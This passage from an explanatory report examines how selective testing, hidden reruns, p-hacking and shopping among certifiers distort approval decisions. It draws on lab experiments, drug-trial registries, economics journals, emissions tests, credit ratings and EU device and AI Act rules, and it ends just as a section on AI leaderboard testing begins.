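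When the bin is blue and approval costs 10, or the bin is red and approval costs 70, the right decision therefore depends on what the applicant knew. The last two columns give the share of projects that approvers accepted in these two cases. Some approvers faced another person, and others faced a computer that always followed the best strategy.

| Bin shown and cost of approval | Applicant's choice of bin | Best decision | Approved, facing a person | Approved, facing a computer |
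|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, 10 | Blind | Approve | 60% | 88% |
| Blue, 10 | Informed | Reject | 43% | 37% |
| Red, 70 | Blind | Approve | 51% | 65% |
| Red, 70 | Informed | Reject | 46% | 46% |

Approvers adjusted in the right direction, but too little. Those who faced the computer knew its strategy and had no person to be generous to, so neither uncertainty about the applicant nor kindness can explain most of their mistakes.

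It is less clear that the approvers were naive about selection. Cotton suggests that some players may have guessed when the calculation was difficult. When players faced a person, they failed to make about one in ten approvals that should have been obvious, rejecting red bins at a cost of 10 or 40 although one red bin alone was worth 50. Approving a red bin at a cost of 70 was also a small mistake, which lost about three points on average, or 33 Canadian cents. The blue bins are better evidence of naivety, because approving one after the computer's informed choice meant a certain loss of ten points, and approvers still did so 37% of the time. However, only 18 approvers took part in each version, and all of them played the rounds with blind choices first, so habits from those rounds may have carried over.

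Selection did not always hurt the approver, because an informed applicant's failure to show a red bin revealed so much. In slides for *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2018) report that approvers did better with informed applicants when approval cost 10 or 40, and worse when it cost 70. In theory, being able to select should sometimes hurt applicants, because it makes approvers suspicious. The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), finds that some of these losses did not occur. When approvers discount selected evidence too little, applicants therefore have more reason to select than the theory implies.

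### Committing to a test in advance

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the applicant commits to a test designed to reveal just enough to win approval. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Lizzeri, Fréchette and Perego (2019) used 384 New York University students to test whether people can do this. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The approver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the applicant earned $2 whenever the approver guessed red.

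Before seeing the ball, the applicant publicly chose a rule for what to report about each color. It then saw the ball and could secretly change its report, but the computer ignored this change with a probability that both players knew. This probability measured the applicant's commitment. In one version the applicant could lie, and in the other it could only tell the truth or say nothing.

With full commitment, the applicant should do equally well in both versions. If it can lie, it should report "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when the ball is blue. If it cannot lie, it should say nothing in those cases and report "blue" otherwise. Either way, the approver would guess red two thirds of the time. The table gives the correlation between the ball's color and the guess of an approver that made no mistakes.

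| Commitment | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

More commitment made applicants reveal less when they could not lie and more when they could, as the theory predicts. But the changes were smaller than predicted, especially for applicants who could not lie. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to "commitment-blind" players, who chose the same strategy they would have chosen without commitment.

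An approver that insists on verifiable evidence may therefore learn more than Kamenica and Gentzkow's result suggests. This advantage could shrink with experienced applicants. A student new to the game finds it hard to design a test that is only just convincing enough, but drug companies design trials routinely.

### Flexible sampling in psychology

Scientists who want to publish a positive finding also decide when to stop and what to report. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations to show that this freedom does more harm than many psychologists thought until the 2010s. The simulations applied the usual cutoff of 0.05 to 15,000 generated data sets with no real effect.

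In one simulation, a researcher tested 20 people in each of two groups and, if the result was not significant, added ten more to each group and tested again. This raised the false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%, close to Pocock's 8% for two looks. A simulated researcher who started with ten people per group and tested again after adding one person to each group, up to 50 per group, got a false positive 22% of the time.

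Stopping rules raised the false-positive rate most when combined with other choices. The rate reached 61% when the researcher could add ten people per group, choose between two outcome measures, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment with 20 students to show what such flexibility can produce. According to their birth dates, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard a different song, with a p-value of 0.04.

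As a remedy, they proposed that researchers choose a stopping rule before collecting data and report it, along with every measure and condition. The rule could be arbitrary, such as stopping at the end of the semester. Looking back at the paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quoted an article that had cited it as a reason to avoid an unnecessarily large sample. That reasoning is mistaken, because a large sample does not raise the false positive rate if the researcher fixes its size in advance.

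The 61% figure is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect and the researcher uses all four freedoms, not the share of positive results that are false. According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), the paper that reported the figure shook the field because it suggested that most published results in psychology could be false. But if half of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true and they detect 80% of real effects, 43% of their positive results would be false when they use all four freedoms. If adding ten people per group were their only freedom, 9% would be false, compared with 6% if they tested only once.

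### How many researchers admit to it

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about their research practices and gave some of them an incentive to answer honestly. Of those given the incentive, 58% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant, compared with 56% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, so respondents without the incentive probably weren't hiding much out of embarrassment. Respondents generally considered the practice defensible. About two thirds admitted to leaving some of a study's outcome measures out of a paper.

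These answers show how many researchers had used a practice, not how many studies it affected. Someone who used it once in a long career counts the same as someone who used it every time. Researchers who planned the extra look at the data and corrected for it could also have answered yes to the question about collecting more data.

The harm depends on how researchers decide whether to continue. If they add ten people per group only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, and otherwise stop, the false positive rate is about 6% under a normal approximation. This compares with 7.7% if they always continue after a nonsignificant result and 22% if they check after every pair. Researchers using any of these three rules could truthfully give the same answer to the survey.

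## Reported results that cluster just past approval thresholds

Surveys count only the researchers who admit to a practice, so economists have also looked for signs of it in reported results. If applicants or researchers often keep testing until they reach a threshold, there may be too many results just past it, a pattern called bunching.

### Measuring the excess

Analysts usually convert each result to a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it differs from zero. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05. Random error spreads results out, so without selection the number of results should change smoothly as the z-score rises, with no jump at 1.96.

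The next table gives made-up counts. In the third column, researchers pushed 30 near misses over the threshold, for instance by dropping a few outliers. In the fourth, they left 30% of all their failures unreported.

| Z-score | No selection | Near misses pushed over | Failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36–1.56 | 120 | 120 | 84 |
| 1.56–1.76 | 110 | 110 | 77 |
| 1.76–1.96 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
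| 1.96–2.16 | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| 2.16–2.36 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2.36–2.56 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

An analyst who sees only the third column can fit a line to the four outer bands, which predicts 90 results just above the threshold. The actual count is 120, which is 30 results, or a third, more than predicted. A simpler test compares the two middle bands. If each of their 190 results were equally likely to fall in either band, the chance of at least 120 landing in the upper one would be less than one in a thousand.

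Leaving out failures produces a step at the threshold instead of a spike, and is harder to prove. The middle bands in the fourth column split 90 to 70, which chance alone would produce about 7% of the time. The missing failures also distort the estimate of what is normal. A line through the outer bands predicts only 77 results just above the threshold, so the analyst would report an excess of 13 even though nobody pushed any result over.

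### Registered drug trials

*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) examines 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes, the measures that decide whether a trial succeeded, from 4,977 drug trials on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. P-hacking means choosing among tests or analyses to get a favorable p-value. Phase II trials usually involve few patients. Phase III trials are larger, and the FDA relies mainly on them.

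Reported z-scores did not spike just above 1.96, the cutoff for statistical significance at the 5% level. But in phase III trials by smaller companies, results just above the cutoff were more common than results just below it, which suggests that some of these companies left out failures. The difference was not statistically significant for the ten largest companies, or for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

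The share of company results that were significant rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III, while it stayed near 35% for universities, government agencies and other sponsors. This rise could be innocent, because companies stop developing drugs that do badly. In the running example, half of all products pass a first test. If applicants retest only those products, 62.5% pass again.

To measure this effect, Adda and colleagues read the phase II protocols, identified the main drug in 1,773 trials, and searched the registry for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing to phase III depended on the phase II result, then weighted each phase II result by that chance. The weighted results show what phase III results should look like if companies only dropped weak drugs and the remaining drugs performed as they had in phase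 II.

| Sponsor | Phase II results followed by a phase III trial | Rise in share of significant results | Share of rise explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 24.6% | 21.9 points | 85% | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 34.4% | 25.8 points | 29% | 18.4 points |

The 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. Adda and colleagues tried 56 definitions of a large company, and the explained share ranged from 57% to 101% for large companies and from 19% to 44% for small ones.

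The method assumes that drugs perform in phase III as they did in phase II, but some phase II successes are luck. In the running example, every product that continues has passed once, so the method would predict that all of them pass again, when only 62.5% do. It can therefore overstate the effect of selective continuation. On the other hand, the method ignores the larger size of phase III trials, which raises the z-score of a drug that works. The percentages are therefore rough. The gap between large and small companies is more convincing, unless small companies enlarge their trials much more between phases than large ones do.

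Adda and colleagues left out Colgate-Palmolive because the way it recorded p-values would alone have created a large spike at the threshold. The company had entered exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, presumably meaning "0.05 or less".

Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, also found no detectable selection in 17,680 results from 5,310 large medical trials. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019*, however, describes an implausible excess of published p-values just below 0.05. Adda and colleagues suggest that registered results may show less of this excess than published ones partly because no editor has selected them.

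### Published economics

The largest dispute over bunching concerns economics journals. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, in *Methods Matter* (2020), collected 21,740 test results from 684 articles that appeared in 25 leading journals in 2015 and 2018. They compared randomized experiments with three methods for finding causes without an experiment:

- Instrumental variables use an outside influence, such as a lottery, to isolate the effect of one factor.
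- Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff.

Among results with z-scores between 1.76 and 2.16, significant results outnumbered insignificant ones by 18% for instrumental variables, 25% for difference-in-differences and 3% for regression discontinuity. Randomized experiments had fewer significant results than insignificant ones. The gap between instrumental variables and experiments remained after Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the authors' experience, the field and the journal. The gap between difference-in-differences and experiments shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

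They also estimated how many results were missing altogether. Assuming that nobody manipulates z-scores above 5, they fitted a curve to those results and extended it to lower z-scores. By this measure, about 16% of insignificant results were missing for instrumental variables, compared with 1.5% for experiments.

Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, objected that rounding can create bunching. If an article prints an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the z-score appears to be 2, just past the threshold, but the unrounded figures could give anything from 1 to 5. In their simulation, half of the results near the threshold were truly above it, but rounding raised the measured share to 54%. When they dropped coarsely rounded results from the real data, the evidence of bunching at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental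 variables.

They also proved that the estimate of missing results is flawed. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests, 100 of which have z-scores above 5, and journals reject 200 insignificant ones. The strong results now make up 12.5% of published tests instead of 10%, so a curve fitted to them is too high even if it has the right shape.

In their reply, Brodeur and colleagues called the result for difference-in-differences their "shakiest finding" and noted that bunching for this method was now larger at the 10% threshold. The adjusted data support them, since 58.5% of the 325 difference-in-differences results within 0.2 of that threshold were on the significant side. The finding about instrumental variables still held after the exchange.

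In November 2026, Faridani revised a test that is much less sensitive to rounding. It checks whether any mixture of true effects, plus ordinary random error, could have produced the observed z-scores. The test detected distortions that neither chance nor rounding could explain in 19,155 of the economics results, across all four groups, including randomized experiments. Seven earlier tests detected no distortions in the same data after a standard correction for rounding.

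These tests cannot identify who selected the results. *Examining publication bias* points out that authors, editors and reviewers can all suppress a null result, but only authors can p-hack. Brodeur and colleagues compared published articles with earlier drafts and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that selection happened before peer review. Authors may still have dropped null results because they expected journals to reject them.

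### Emissions tests and product ratings

Retesting a car costs far less than repeating a drug trial. In Mexico City, owners whose cars pass an emissions test can normally drive every day, while those whose cars fail must leave them at home at least one day a week, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016). An owner whose car fails can retest it or bribe a technician. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6% of owners paid $20 to get around the test.

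In a 2012 draft, Oliva uses a statistical test to find centers where technicians took bribes, then uses results from centers with little cheating to predict every car's chance of passing if tested honestly. Oliva also models owners' decisions to retest or cheat. The resulting estimate does not depend on bunching. Looking for readings just under the limit could have missed much of the bribery, because a technician who substitutes a clean car's reading for a dirty one's can produce a result well within the limit.

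Car owners can get a pass by retesting or by bribing the technician, and the two options compete on price. Suppose each retest costs $10. An owner whose car has a 3/4 chance of passing pays about $13 on average to get through, and one whose car has a 1/4 chance pays $40. A $20 bribe would appeal only to the owner of the dirtier car. If the regulator doubled the retest fee to discourage repeated attempts, the owner of the cleaner car would expect to pay $27 and might bribe the technician too. Oliva's policy analysis considers more expensive retests together with an end to cheating.

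Bunching at a rating boundary may also reflect a real improvement. Suppose a fuel economy label rounds to the nearest mile per gallon and a car achieves 29.3. The carmaker could retest it until it gets a lucky 29.5, or fit better tires so that it actually achieves 29.5. Both would add to the number of cars just past the boundary. If a regulator bought the cars from dealers and tested them again, the unchanged cars would average 29.3 and the improved ones 29.5.

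### Bunching without concealment

When every result is public, an applicant stops testing as soon as the results meet the approval standard. In the running example, every approved product is therefore exactly one pass ahead, which is the most extreme bunching possible. Yet the applicant has hidden nothing, and the approver's belief about those products is correct.

Planning the sample size can also produce bunching. Researchers often choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of a significant result. If their guesses about the effect are correct, their z-scores will center on 2.8. Significant results will then outnumber insignificant ones by 18% among z-scores between 1.76 and 2.16, the same imbalance that Brodeur and colleagues found for instrumental variables. They reply that researchers have the most control over sample size in randomized experiments, where this imbalance did not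 appear.

The planning example shows why simply comparing results on either side of a threshold can mislead. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) omits this comparison because true effects alone can create a hump in the z-scores. Marginal Revolution's *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020) quotes a blog post that goes further, arguing that more bunching just past the 5% threshold does not make a body of research less trustworthy.

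To distinguish these explanations, an approver needs records other than the reported results.

| Possible cause of bunching | Record that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The applicant stopped at the standard and reported everything | A complete log of runs that matches the report |
| Researchers planned the sample to be just large enough | A protocol from before the study that gives the planned size |
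| Rounding | The unrounded results |
| Someone left out failed studies | A registry that also lists studies without results |
| The applicant hid reruns | Retest records or usage logs that the applicant does not control |
| Fabrication | The original data and an independent repeat of the test |

How approved products perform later can reveal hidden reruns, even without a log of the tests. In the running example, 25% of products approved with one more pass than failures in public results are bad, compared with 37% if every applicant showed one pass from three secret runs. If the products' true quality eventually becomes clear, following 100 of them would usually be enough to tell these two situations apart.

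The approver would learn much less by repeating the same imperfect test once on each approved product. About 62.5% of the products would pass if the applicants had hidden nothing, and 56.5% if they had hidden reruns. The approver would need to retest about 500 products to tell the two cases apart as reliably.

### Concealment without bunching

An applicant with eight secret runs can stop at the first z-score above 1.96, or complete all eight and report the highest. Either way, a useless product has an 18% chance of passing, compared with 2.5% for a single run. Stopping at the threshold leaves a jump at 1.96 in the distribution of reported z-scores, which honest reporting cannot produce, but reporting the highest of the eight does not.

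Faridani proves that reporting the best run can be impossible to detect from the reported scores. The simplest case has two runs and three independent numbers, A, B and C, each drawn from a standard normal distribution:

reported score = A + max(B, C)

Suppose each reported score equals A + max(B, C), where A, B and C are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one standard error. If A is the product's true effect and B and C are the random errors in two runs, the applicant has reported the better run. The same scores would result from a single honest run in which max(B, C) was the true effect and A was the error. No analysis of the scores alone could show which explanation is correct, although the average true effect is zero under the dishonest one and 0.56 standard errors under the honest one.

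Reporting the best of eight runs can look like honest reporting only if true effects vary enough from product to product. If every product were useless, the reported scores would have a variance of 0.37, whereas honestly reported scores must have a variance of at least 1.

Elliott and colleagues likewise find that reporting the smallest of several p-values is much harder to detect than stopping at a threshold. Even stopping at a threshold produces the familiar hump of results only in special cases. In *Detecting p-hacking* (2019), they therefore derived other conditions to test. For example, when nobody is selecting results, smaller p-values should be at least as common as larger ones across the whole range. But journals' choice of which results to publish can also violate some of these conditions, so a violation does not prove that researchers p-hacked.

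All of these methods need many results. Faridani shows that when true effects vary, no valid test can reliably detect selection unless the share of manipulated results is large compared with 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of results. For 10,000 results, 1/√*n* is 1%. For a company with 25 results, it is 20%, so the company could manipulate several of them without leaving a detectable pattern.

Bunching may also be absent because the threshold is too easy to reach. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) checked for bunching and found only three estimates within 0.10 of the 5% threshold. Some of the studies used data from commercial learning platforms with millions of observations, so even tiny effects were significant. A researcher who wanted to exaggerate the loss of learning could have chosen the largest of several estimates, none of them near the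 threshold.

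## Reapplying after rejection and choosing among certifiers

A rejected applicant can return to the same approver, with or without new evidence, or take its product to a different one. Each option gives a bad product another chance at approval. The first approver still has the old file, but a new one may never learn about the rejection.

### Going back to the same approver

Suppose each application in the running example must include two new tests, which are free for the applicant. A first application must pass both tests to reach the break-even belief of 3/4. This rule rejects 44% of good products on their first application.

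| Policy on second applications | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Approver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 56% | 6% | 0.19 |
| One allowed, and all four tests count | 77% | 9% | 0.26 |
| One allowed, and the approver ignores the old tests | 81% | 12% | 0.22 |
| No limit, and the approver ignores the old tests | 100% | 100% | −1.00 |

The approver does best if it allows a second application and counts the test results from both. An applicant that began with one pass and one failure can then win approval with two more passes, but one that began with two failures cannot. Even an approver that ignores the old tests gains from allowing one reapplication, because many of its first refusals were mistakes. But if it allows unlimited reapplications, every bad product eventually passes two tests in the same application.

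An applicant who resubmits the same evidence should get the same decision if the approver applies a fixed rule. The decision may change if it depended on who reviewed the file or on the agency's priorities at the time. The applicant is then sampling reviewers rather than retesting the product. A second review can correct a reviewer's mistake, but an approver that lets the later opinion replace the earlier one gives the applicant an extra chance of approval without new evidence.

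Charging companies more to apply, in order to discourage weak applications, can make false approvals more common and false rejections rarer, as Carpenter and Ting show in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In their model, a company knows more than the regulator about its product, can run up to two public tests, and pays to apply. The regulator approves borderline applications just often enough that a company with a doubtful product breaks even by applying. If approval is worth ten times the cost of applying, the regulator approves one in ten borderline applications. If the cost doubles, it approves two in ten. The regulator accepts this because, on average, it neither gains nor loses by approving a borderline application.

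The cost of testing has a less consistent effect, which depends on how long a company tests before applying. Large companies can test cheaply, so one with a doubtful product would rather test again than apply early. Their early applications are therefore more credible, and the regulator approves more of them, including more bad ones. The pattern reverses after long testing, because a small company that kept paying for expensive tests has shown confidence in its product. Carpenter and Ting found support for this reversal in FDA approvals, using two measures of false approval.

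### Drugs that FDA refused at first

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) followed 302 new drugs first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved half at the first attempt. Companies resubmitted 87 of the 151 refused drugs by June 2013, and the FDA approved 71 of those: 55 on the second attempt, 13 on the third and three on later attempts.

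The chance of eventual approval depended on why the FDA had refused the drug. The next table gives the results by reason, with two rows calculated from the totals that Sacks and colleagues report.

| Problems behind the first refusal | Drugs refused | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Effectiveness and safety | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Manufacturing or labeling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |
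| All refusals | 151 | 71 (47%) |

Refusals over effectiveness were the hardest to reverse. If retrying were mainly a way to succeed by luck, they should have been among the easiest, since trial results vary by chance. In 11 of the refused applications, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and FDA later approved none of these drugs.

Sacks and colleagues classify the reasons for refusal. They don't classify what each resubmission contained, but the reasons suggest what companies had to add. In 24 cases FDA was unsure about the dose, and in 20 the trials had measured something that did not show a meaningful benefit to patients. A company might need a new trial to solve either problem, but it could often address a safety concern with a warning on the label or a program to manage the risk. The time from first refusal to approval, including FDA's further review,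 was at most six and a half years. The median was 435 days, which leaves little time for a large new trial.

These figures probably understate how many refused drugs eventually succeed, because companies whose drugs FDA refused in 2012 had only months to resubmit them before the study ended. The 82% success rate among resubmitted drugs is a poor guide to what would happen if every company tried again, because companies gave up on 64 drugs, presumably including many with problems they could not fix.

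The case for allowing second applications is still strong. If every first refusal had been final, patients would have lost 71 of the 222 drugs that FDA approved. A later approval does not prove that the refusal was wrong, since the evidence may have been too weak at the time. But few of the later approvals seem to have been serious mistakes. Of all the approved drugs in the study, companies had withdrawn only one for safety reasons, the painkiller valdecoxib.

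FDA knows which drugs it has refused, but outsiders often do not. Companies rarely disclose the full reasons for a refusal, according to an FDA analysis described in Pink Sheet's *Reader, Be Wary*. FDA traditionally released its refusal letters only after it had approved the drug, Regulatory Focus reported. In July 2025 FDA published more than 200 letters from applications made between 2020 and 2024. All of them concerned products that FDA later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*), so an estimate of the chance of approval after a refusal based only on these letters would have been 100%.

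In September 2025 FDA released 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It stopped publishing them in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition, and resumed in July with 14 letters, Fierce Biotech reported. One of them was the third refusal of the same cancer drug combination. Publication makes little difference to FDA's own decisions on repeat applications, but is more useful to investors and to regulators in other countries where the company might apply next.

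### Trying several certifiers

Many products do not have to go through a single agency. Private certifiers assess medical devices in Europe, and rating agencies assess bonds. Suppose each certifier passes 80% of good products and 10% of bad ones, and the certifiers' mistakes are independent. An applicant that can try three of them gets at least one certificate for a bad product with probability

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

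With five certifiers, the probability that at least one approves a bad product is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If one certificate is enough and nobody learns of the refusals, applying to several certifiers has the same effect as hiding failed runs of a test. When half of all products are good, a certificate from the only certifier justifies a belief of 0.89 that the product is good. If the applicant could have tried five certifiers, the correct belief is 0.71, which is below the break-even belief of 3/4.

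The result changes considerably if the approver sees every verdict. Suppose it approves once its belief reaches 3/4. After one refusal and one certificate, its belief is 0.64, so it asks for another certificate.

| Certifiers available | Bad products approved, refusals hidden | Good products approved, refusals hidden | Bad products approved, refusals disclosed | Good products approved, refusals disclosed |
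|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 27% | 99% | 11% | 93% |
| 5 | 41% | Nearly 100% | 13% | 98% |

Disclosing refusals removes most of the extra false approvals but still lets nearly all good products recover from an unlucky first refusal. This works only if later certifiers form their own opinions. If they copied the first refusal, only 80% of good products would be approved.

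Certifiers may also agree because they read the same file and miss the same flaw. If their verdicts always match, a bad product's chance of approval stays at 10% no matter how many certifiers the applicant tries, and if one certifier refuses a good product, the others will too. If their verdicts always match on half of all products and are independent on the other half, a bad product's chance is 19% with three certifiers and 25% with five.

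Differences in strictness between certifiers can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose four certifiers each pass 2.5% of bad products and a fifth passes 40%. An applicant that knows which certifier is lenient has a 40% chance of getting a bad product passed on its first attempt, but an official who checked only the average pass rate for bad products would still see 10%.

### Choosing how strict a certifier to face

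A lenient certifier is less attractive if buyers know that it is lenient. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies an applicant that picks one certifier from a range. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more buyers or lets the applicant charge more.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the model for a company that wants others to adopt its technology as an industry standard. The benefit to users is

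*a* + *b* + *c*

where *a* is the technology's known strength, *b* is quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* is any concession the company makes, such as cheaper licenses. Users adopt an endorsed technology if they expect this sum to be at least zero. The certifier cares about users but also gives some weight to the company's profit, and certifiers differ in that weight.

Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If *a* is −0.6, users need hidden quality to average at least 0.6. A certifier that rejects the worst fifth of technologies is strict enough, because the rest average 0.6. If *a* is −0.9, the company needs a certifier that rejects the worst four fifths. A concession worth 0.1 would let it use one that rejects three fifths, doubling its chance of endorsement from 20% to 40%. Companies with weaker technologies therefore choose stricter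 certifiers and concede more. Much like Kamenica and Gentzkow's applicant, they choose an assessment just strict enough to persuade users.

Chiao and colleagues compared the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting organizations. Those friendlier to companies demanded fewer concessions and tended to work in more mature fields, where the researchers expected technologies to be better. The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields with many competing organizations, as the theory predicts when companies can choose among them. These are correlations, and a field's maturity is only a rough measure of how good its technologies are.

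### Applying to the toughest certifier first

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) lets the applicant try again after a refusal. For example, researchers often submit a paper to a leading journal and move down the rankings if it is rejected. Because journals do not publish lists of rejected papers, readers wonder whether a paper in a lesser journal has already been rejected elsewhere. That suspicion makes the lesser journal less attractive as a first choice, so more authors start at the top, which justifies the suspicion.

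A small example shows why authors might benefit if rejections were public. Suppose half of papers are excellent, the top journal accepts only those, and the lesser journal accepts every paper. A paper is worth 2 to its author if readers know it is excellent, 1 if they know it is not, and 1.5 if they cannot tell. Publishing a period later reduces the value by 10%.

| Authors' strategy | Average value to an author |
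|---|---|
| All go straight to the lesser journal | 1.50 |
| One author tries the top journal first, and the others do not | 1.68 |
| All try the top journal first | 1.45 |

When rejections are secret, each author does better by trying the top journal first, whatever the others do, and all get 1.45. If rejections were public, an author who tried the top journal first would get only 1.45 if the others went to the lesser journal, so all the authors could settle on the lesser journal and get 1.50. Readers would then learn less, because they could no longer tell excellent papers from the rest. Farhi and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure never hurts sellers as a group in their basic model but may help or hurt buyers.

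This conclusion doesn't apply to a bad product submitted to one certifier after another until one approves it by mistake. In the model, every certifier of a given type reaches the same verdict, and none approves a worthless product. When verdicts vary by chance, buyers can also use disclosure to judge which certificates to distrust. Farhi and colleagues acknowledge that the case for disclosure is stronger if buyers are naive.

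### Shopping for credit ratings

Naive buyers are central to models of credit ratings. In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, as Farhi and colleagues describe it, rating agencies give unbiased forecasts, issuers publish only the ratings they like, and investors do not allow for this selection. Shopping for ratings does more harm when agencies make larger errors. If two agencies' errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the higher rating is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the bias, even though neither agency favors the issuer. Skreta and Veldkamp offered this as an explanation for inflated ratings of complex securities.

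*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds agencies that may inflate their ratings. An issuer sees a proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. Some investors allow for this inflation and selection, while others take ratings at face value. Two competing agencies can serve the market worse than one in this model, because the issuer has more chances to get a good rating. In a version where agencies' reputations develop over two periods, a single agency is always more efficient.

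If rating agencies are honest and as accurate as the test in the running example, a single agency would give a good rating to 25% of bad bonds. With two agencies, 44% of bad bonds would get at least one good rating. An investor who sees one good rating and takes it at face value believes the bond is good with probability 3/4. But the issuer would have published the second rating too if it had been good, so the correct probability is 1/2.

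An investor may not know whether the issuer asked for a second rating. If half of issuers ask only one agency, the correct belief after a single good rating is 0.64. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* argues that this uncertainty makes shopping possible, because investors cannot assume that every missing rating was bad.

In June 2008 the three largest rating agencies made a deal with New York's attorney general to charge issuers upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide unfavorable ones. Preventing that requires automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. Upfront payment may also weaken an agency's incentive to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues recommend oversight of agencies' methods.

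### Medical devices in Europe

In the European Union (EU), private firms called notified bodies assess most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. National authorities approve these firms, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. A device that passes can carry the CE mark, which allows its sale throughout the EU. The mark includes the notified body's identification number, but few patients or doctors are likely to know how strict that body is. A manufacturer that picks a lenient body therefore loses much less credibility than Lerner and Tirole's applicant would.

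In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant. Its file described a metal-on-metal design resembling one that its manufacturer had already recalled because it failed too often. The reporters found a notified body that was prepared to approve it. Because they were looking for lenient bodies, the investigation could not measure how often notified bodies approve dangerous devices. But a manufacturer with a bad device would look for them too, and approval from just one could give the device access to the whole EU market.

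The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, restricts shopping among certifiers. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies, it must disclose any earlier application to another body that it withdrew before a decision, and any earlier refusal. Notified bodies must also report withdrawn applications to each other through an EU database. Without this last rule, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw first and apply elsewhere with no refusal on its record.

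A manufacturer can still apply to one body after another, so a good device can be approved after a mistaken refusal. The rules resemble the disclosed case in the earlier table, except that the next body can decide alone to approve the device and does not have to give the refusal any fixed weight. The rules do little about a manufacturer that finds out informally which body is most lenient and applies there first, because it would have no refusal to declare.

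### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also relies on notified bodies, but only for some of the systems it classifies as high-risk. Developers of most stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, assess their own compliance. Biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside assessment, particularly if the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in a medical device goes through the device assessment, so it falls under the device rules on repeated applications.

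The AI Act has similar but less detailed rules for outside assessments under its own procedure. The developer must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to any other notified body. Notified bodies must tell each other which certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. Unlike the device rules, the Act does not explicitly require developers to list earlier refusals, or notified bodies to report applications that developers withdrew before a decision. A developer that withdraws in time and reapplies with a modified system may therefore be harder to trace.

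The Act removes the choice of certifier for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. If such a system needs an outside assessment, a public authority carries it out.

None of these rules has a track record yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028.

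## Choosing the best of many private variants on AI leaderboards

AI companies already test unreleased models repeatedly on public leaderboards and publish only some of the results. A good result earns a higher rank rather than permission to release a model, but this is the best-documented case of repeated private testing in AI.

### How voters rank models

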